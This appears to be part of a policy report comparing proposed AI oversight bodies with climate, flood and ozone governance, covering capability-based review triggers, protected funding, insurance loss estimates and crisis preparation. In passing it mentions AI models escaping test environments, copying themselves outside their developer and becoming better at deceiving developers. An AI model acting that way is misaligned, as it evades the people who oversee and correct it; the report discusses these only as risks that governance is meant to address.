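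The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must produce a summary report every year. Their mandate excludes military uses of AI. When the General Assembly approved the members in February 2026, the United States voted against them.

Neither body recommends particular policies. The UN panel presents its work to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other groups, but the meeting cannot set binding limits as the ozone treaty's members can. The UN panel is more secure because it rests on a General Assembly resolution, while the safety report depends on the continued support of a few governments, above all Britain's.

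### The four public bodies compared

Of the four AI oversight bodies, California's and the EU's have the clearest legal duties, and the British institute has the most technical capacity for its size. All four have much weaker arrangements for slow harms than for sudden ones.

| | California's OES | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
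| Assessment | Receives developers' own summaries, by default every three months | Tests models and studies some social effects | Can test models and demand documents | Tests models, mainly for security threats |
| Mandate | Set by SB 53, for sudden catastrophes only | Set by ministers | Set by the AI Act, which is broad enough to cover slow harms | Set by the Commerce Department |
| Money | $618,000 and two positions proposed for SB 53 in 2026–27 | About £66 million a year in 2025 | Mostly an existing EU program, with about 140 staff planned | Up to $10 million in fiscal year 2024 |
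| Triggers | Incident reports, mostly after death, injury or catastrophic damage | None in law | Incident reports and scientists' alerts | None in law |
| International machinery | None, though other states have similar laws | Staffs the International AI Safety Report | Rules that bind foreign companies selling in the EU | Works with institutes in other countries |
| Protection from being cut | Duties need a new law to remove, but staff depend on the yearly budget | Ministers could close it without a new law | Powers need a new EU law to remove, but the Commission controls staffing | Very little, as the changes of 2025 showed |

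## Which designs could work for AI oversight

Governments could copy the design of Britain's Climate Change Committee, an independent adviser whose recommendations ministers must answer, almost unchanged. None of the four AI oversight bodies works alongside anything like it. Long-term assessments, protected funds and agreed triggers would also help, but they would have to work much faster than their climate versions and use information that companies now keep private. The ozone treaty's adjustable limits are the hardest to copy, because nobody can measure AI development from outside the way scientists measure a gas in the air.

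### What each design depended on

The designs that worked had most of these four things: an indicator that officials could measure, enough time between the first warning and the harm, information in public hands, and someone who could pay. AI meets some of these conditions much better than others.

| Design | What it relied on | Does AI meet the condition? | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser whom ministers must answer (Climate Change Committee) | A legal duty to reply and, for emissions, one number to check | A legislature can copy the duty, but there is no single number | Almost as it is |
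| Separate assessment of slow risks (*Chronic Risks Analysis*) | Published evidence about long-term trends | Yes for jobs, but companies hold much of the evidence about models | With changes |
| Ring-fenced fund (Dutch Delta Fund) | A steady payer and work that officials can plan years ahead | A few rich companies could pay, but the work is harder to plan | With changes |
| Agreed triggers (Bangladesh, Thames Estuary) | A measure that moves before the harm, with time to act | Partly, because capability is measurable but its link to harm is not well known | With changes |
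| Set-aside from disaster spending (BRIC) | Large and regular spending on disasters | No, because there is no such spending on AI disasters | Not at all |
| Adjustable treaty limits (Montreal Protocol) | Few producers, good substitutes and independent measurement | Only the first | Not at present |

The adviser needs the fewest changes because its influence comes from a legal duty, which a legislature can impose for any subject. The results may still disappoint, because AI's slow effects are more like climate adaptation than emissions. Britain has no single number to meet on adaptation and has made little progress. An AI adviser would probably be better at showing which promises ministers had broken than at reducing the overall risk, at least until people agreed on what to measure.

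A separate assessment is also easy to start because governments already collect figures on employment and tax revenue. But it needs responsible departments and review dates, which the British version lacks.

### A measure that grows tenfold in a year

The best-known indicator of AI capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined it as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that this task length now doubles about every 3.6 months. If that pace held, the growth between two reviews would be:

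growth = 2^(months between reviews ÷ 3.6)

A year contains about 3.3 doublings, which multiply the measure by ten. Five years contain almost 17.

| Time between reviews | An institution with that schedule | Growth in the measure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | California's default for developers' risk summaries | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | The UN's scientific panel on AI | 10 times |
| 2 years | The Climate Change Committee's adaptation reports | 100 times |
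| 4 years | The possible gap between editions of the *Chronic Risks Analysis* | 10,000 times |
| 5 years | The UK's climate risk assessment | 100,000 times |

The last rows are not forecasts, because they would mean tasks that take one person well over a thousand years, 100,000 times the 27 hours that public models can now reach. The trend could also slow down. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post from early 2026, described the same pace and predicted it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and reward took up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets, but it had not slowed by November.

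Small errors also matter more over long periods. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. That is reassuring for a yearly review, because a 10 percent error in either direction gives growth of between 8 and 13 times over the year. Over five years, the same error gives growth of between 36,000 and 376,000 times. An oversight body that reviews every five years therefore can't plan for a particular level of capability, even if the trend is sound.

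London's flood plan counts back from a limit to a decision date, and the same method shows how early a government would have to act on AI. Suppose lawmakers want a rule in force before models can complete 320-hour tasks, and a new law takes 18 months to pass and take effect. Task length doubles five times in 18 months, so they have to start when models can complete 10-hour tasks. The danger will look remote then, and politicians will find it as hard to act as the mayor did with the flood project. If an existing law already lets officials issue an order within a week, they can wait until models are within about 5 percent of the limit. Powers that a legislature grants in advance are therefore more useful for AI than for sea-level rise.

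### What task length leaves out

METR's measure covers mostly software work with answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that the speedup might not extend to tasks that are harder to check. METR also tried some of those harder-to-check tasks for its November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

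Work inside companies seems to be messier than the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the benchmark estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. A regulator should therefore not treat a 27-hour result as proof that a model can replace an employee for three days, although the gap does not mean that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. The internal figures may be closer to real use, but the companies produce them and could stop publishing them.

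Task length is also an uneven scale for AI capability. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability works like degrees Celsius, where one more unit always means the same amount of change. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The relationship between task length and difficulty was more regular outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes. Multiples of task length are therefore a more reasonable guide for today's models than they were for early ones, but a model that can do tasks ten times as long is not ten times as dangerous.

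The indicator is also getting more expensive, unlike a tide gauge, which costs about the same to run however high the sea gets. METR has to pay skilled people to do each task to find out how long it takes them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost more than $1 million. If task length grows tenfold in a year, the equivalent test next year would cost more than $10 million, and each attempt would take eight working weeks.

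Task length doesn't directly measure jobs, public trust or human influence over institutions. Those probably change more slowly than the models, because it takes time for companies to reorganize and people to change their habits. An annual survey may be enough to track them, even if the models need more frequent testing.

### Reviews that follow capability

A fixed date has the advantage that nobody can argue about whether it has arrived. A review that follows capability keeps up with the technology, but only while someone keeps measuring. A law can use both, with whichever comes first setting off the review. In the following sketch, all the numbers are invented:

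1. Two testing organizations with different funders publish the task-length measure every month, and the law uses the higher result.
2. When the measure reaches four times its level at the last review, or after 12 months, an independent adviser has 30 days to publish an assessment. It covers the models and the latest figures on work and public trust.
3. Ministers have another 30 days to answer each recommendation.
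4. If a tester misses two monthly results in a row, or a developer refuses to allow testing, the review starts anyway.

If task length doubles every 3.6 months, it quadruples in just over seven months, which would trigger the adviser's review before the 12-month limit. Task length would grow by nearly half during the 60 days that the assessment and replies take. If it doubled only once a year, the 12-month limit would trigger the review instead.

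This trigger would often go off at the wrong time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for a model released early in the year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. With a starting point of 12 hours, the trigger would be at 48 hours, which was already inside that interval.

This imprecision is tolerable when deciding whether to hold a review. Under the cost-loss rule, an early review that costs $1 million and would prevent $50 million of harm is worth holding if the chance that something has gone wrong exceeds 2 percent. If delaying a model's release costs $400 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm, that chance has to exceed 40 percent. Task length alone could hardly justify the delay, so officials would need evidence about the particular model, such as an escape from its test environment.

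The trigger also has basis risk, as Malawi's drought insurance did. A model could become much better at deceiving its developer without being able to do longer tasks. The adviser should therefore be able to start a review without waiting for the index, but not to cancel one that the index has started.

### Who would pay

Taxpayers usually pay for flood defenses because nobody caused the flood. In AI, a few companies create much of the risk and spend far more than the bodies that oversee them. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the British policy institute Chatham House, cites an estimate that the largest cloud computing companies would make capital investments of $527 billion in 2026. Britain originally gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million for two years. On this condition, AI is a better candidate for a protected fund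 than dikes are.

Trout (2024) proposes that developers above a certain computing threshold pay a fee for every training run, with higher fees for riskier runs, in return for government cover against disasters. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers receive interest but can lose their money if a disaster happens. Developers with worse safety practices would pay more interest. Both schemes give companies a reason to be careful, but both depend on good estimates of the risk. A fee based on computing power would also miss companies that learn to build capable models with less. Income from the fee could fall sharply in a year with few training runs, as could income from the bonds in a year with little demand from investors.

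An oversight body would therefore need a budget floor. Using invented numbers again, a law could set its yearly income as:

income = the larger of $50 million and 0.05 percent of developers' spending on computing

If developers spend $200 billion, the body receives $100 million. If their spending falls to $60 billion, the percentage would yield only $30 million, so together they pay the $50 million floor instead. The law reserves 40 percent of the income for slow risks, or $40 million in the first case and $20 million in the second. In an emergency, the body's head can borrow up to a quarter of the reserved money for 90 days, but must announce the loan and repay it from the emergency budget. At the floor, that leaves at least $15 million for long-term work throughout the emergency.

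The same limits should apply to staff. A legislature could still repeal the floor, but it would have to do so openly. Companies that pay for their own oversight may expect lenient treatment. They would find it harder to bargain over the charge if the law set it and the tax authority collected it.

### Pricing a disaster that has not happened

Any fee or budget would be easier to defend with an estimate of what an AI disaster might cost. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggest getting one from insurers. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government agreed to share extreme terrorism losses with the insurance industry. Since 2016, the Treasury has also run a yearly "data call" as part of that program. It works like this:

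1. Treasury officials write a detailed scenario, including the place and the kinds of buildings affected.
2. Insurers estimate the total losses, and work out how much they and the government would each have to pay. All but the smallest have had to take part since 2017.
3. A contractor combines the answers and gives the Treasury anonymous totals.

In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centers in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. Estimated losses in an earlier case, an attack on nuclear power plants, exceeded $240 billion. The terrorism insurance program costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

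Carpenter and colleagues want the same exercise for AI catastrophes. They point out that terrorism also seemed uninsurable in 2001, when there was little relevant history, and they expect underwriters' habits to discourage exaggeration. A critic could reply that insurers are withdrawing from AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and that insurers lack the loss data they need to price AI cover. It recommends starting with a federal database of AI incidents.

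The reply is a good argument against relying on private cover soon, but a weaker one against the data call, which asks insurers for estimates and does not require them to sell AI policies. Insurers already know what it costs when a port closes or a cloud service fails, whatever the cause. They know much less about how likely an AI system is to cause such an event, but the data call mainly estimates the size of the loss. Carpenter and colleagues also accept that AI disasters might spread much further than a terrorist attack. Within those limits, the proposal seems cheap enough to try, and it could provide the loss figure (*L*) in the cost-loss rule. It would do little for chronic risks, since people cannot file an insurance claim for a gradual loss of influence over their government.

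### What companies know and what they would do

Governments don't hold most of the information that a trigger or an adviser would need. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had unusually good access to the company, but Anthropic had the right to remove anything from the report that was not already public. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk but not most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, to avoid helping other developers move faster, is legitimate, but outsiders cannot check the conclusions without that evidence. By contrast, scientists could detect China's CFC-11 emissions without its permission.

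An AI advisory body would need a legal right to see confidential evidence, secure facilities, and penalties for leaks. It could then publish its conclusions and say how much they relied on material it had to withhold. The EU AI Office can already demand documents, so these arrangements would be much easier to set up in the EU than in Britain or the United States, where testing is voluntary.

Evidence about a model also doesn't show what its developer, or anyone else, would do in an emergency. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm. They set internal thresholds for stricter safeguards but include little about how companies, infrastructure operators and governments would respond together if prevention failed. One neglected example is a model that copies itself outside the company but fails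 to improve itself, leaving nobody sure how dangerous it is. Companies have little reason to prepare for such cases, because they would bear the cost while everyone shared the benefit.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write scenarios, and each organization would file a plan stating what would make it act, what it would do, and which resources it had reserved. The public authority running the registry would look for gaps and conflicts in the plans. A cloud provider, for example, might be waiting for a request from a developer that was itself waiting for the government. Organizations could also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

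This is close to an agreed trigger, but it also lets everyone see what the others intend to do. It doesn't need all countries to join, and a small version would need only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises. The main danger, which Mengesha acknowledges, is that organizations file impressive plans they can't carry out. British officials left most of the recommendations from Exercise Cygnus unfinished, so the registry would need unannounced drills and someone to publish what was left undone. Nobody has yet tested the idea with AI companies.

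### Preparing before a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think binding global rules on AI are currently close to impossible. The United States and China put national advantage first, and other countries fear losing access to the technology. A severe crisis could briefly change this, so governments should prepare now the agreements they would want to reach afterward.

The evidence comes from three earlier crises. Reforms after the 2007–08 financial crisis succeeded because the crisis harmed all the major powers, regulators already had suitable institutions, people broadly agreed on what had happened, and someone had the authority to act. The response to the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack worked within countries for similar reasons. COVID-19 was large enough to force cooperation, but governments disagreed about its origin, competed for vaccines and had given the World Health Organization no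 means of enforcing its rules. Three cases chosen for their variety cannot establish which conditions are necessary, but they show that a large disaster is not enough.

The paper recommends several preparations:

- Governments should draft modular treaties in advance. Negotiators had a draft of the Kigali Amendment, which extended the ozone treaty, years before countries were ready to agree on it.
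- They should give AI safety institutes a formal role in crises, with the money to perform it.
- Emergency powers should start automatically under agreed conditions, with courts and legislatures overseeing their use.
- Companies should build ways to shut down their systems, and set up emergency channels to governments.

Recent events in California support part of this argument. Lawmakers introduced bills on loss of control less than five months after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in, and they could draw on an expert report and an earlier vetoed bill. The attention may fade, as concern about levees did in New Orleans after Katrina.

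The strategy has two weaknesses. A slow risk may never produce a crisis. The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, for example, would give governments no obvious moment to bring out a draft treaty. The first crisis might also be too severe to recover from. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider extinction a likely result of the current course. They want countries to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal ability to halt dangerous AI development everywhere, before there is the political will to use it.

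Wilkinson and colleagues are much more pessimistic about the danger than Chatham House, but their practical advice overlaps. Both want the capacity to intervene to be in place before most governments are willing to use it. Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach second-best, and it makes sense as a supplement to the yearly duties and reserved budgets that a single country can adopt without waiting for a crisis.

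### One body or two

There are good reasons for one AI oversight body to handle both emergencies and slow-building risks. Few people can evaluate the most capable models, and companies would rather deal with one group of evaluators. Staff who investigate an incident may also be the first to notice a trend. FEMA's experience before Katrina showed the risk of separating preparation from response. Wilkinson and colleagues favor combining the two roles by adding crisis duties to safety institutes that already do research and have agreements with the leading developers.

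The main argument for separating emergency response from long-term planning is that emergencies can pull planners away from their work. Britain's pandemic team lost staff to Brexit planning, while the Dutch Delta Commissioner's staff are not responsible for evacuations, so a flood need not interrupt their planning. AI incidents may be so frequent that a combined body would never return to its long-term work. The two jobs also require different relationships with companies and ministers. An emergency team needs companies to contact it immediately and may have to keep their secrets, while a long-term adviser has to criticize the government in public, and sometimes the emergency team as well.

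Two bodies with shared data seem the better choice for a country that can afford them, though the historical comparisons do not settle the matter, because FEMA and the Dutch program differ in far more than their structure. The emergency body would employ most of the technical staff and run the tests. A much smaller advisory body would have its own budget, a legal right to see the test results and incident reports, and a duty to publish. This would separate only the long-term review and keep preparedness and response together, unlike the reorganization of FEMA. A smaller country could use one body with a protected long-term team.

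### Is climate policy a poor model?

Some writers doubt that AI policy should borrow from climate policy at all, partly because AI is developing so quickly. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* notes that both risks are global and possibly irreversible, but that some experts expect catastrophic AI risks within several years rather than decades. *Governing the Unprecedented* favors learning from climate policy but criticizes existing comparisons for underestimating how quickly AI is moving. This is a strong objection to five-year cycles, as the growth figures show. It is much weaker against a duty to reply or a budget floor, because a legislature can attach either to any timetable.

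The other objection is that climate governance has not worked. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* calls the climate crisis the main example of the world's failure to solve collective problems, and says the same failure is holding back AI rules. Route Fifty's *AI is moving fast. Climate policy provides valuable lessons* (2025) recommends climate governance's flexible methods but warns about its loopholes, competing interests and slowness. But the failure has been mostly international. In Britain, the Climate Change Act made governments publish plans and defend them in court.

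International climate policy is more useful as a warning. Tech Policy Press' *After Paris* notes that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, did not limit China's emissions because it classed China as a developing country. American politicians objected that the treaty would put their economy at a disadvantage. An AI agreement that left out either China or the United States would probably face the same objection. The incentives to cooperate may be even weaker in AI, because governments expect the leading country to gain a military and economic advantage. The ozone treaty's fund could pay to convert a refrigerator factory, but no fund could easily compensate a country for giving up a lead it considered decisive.

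AI also has no fixed substance for controls to limit. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that people can copy technical knowledge and trained models indefinitely, whereas nuclear weapons need scarce materials. Advanced chips are scarce too, but better algorithms can reduce the number a developer needs. The ozone treaty's members knew which gases to limit and by how much. Mengesha cites climate-game experiments in which players stopped cooperating when they did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay, and nobody knows where it lies for AI.

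Governments could still copy the ozone treaty's adjustment procedure in a draft agreement. The limits would work only if members could detect large training runs without relying on developers' own reports. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest investing in chips that report how they are being used, but this technology does not yet exist at scale.
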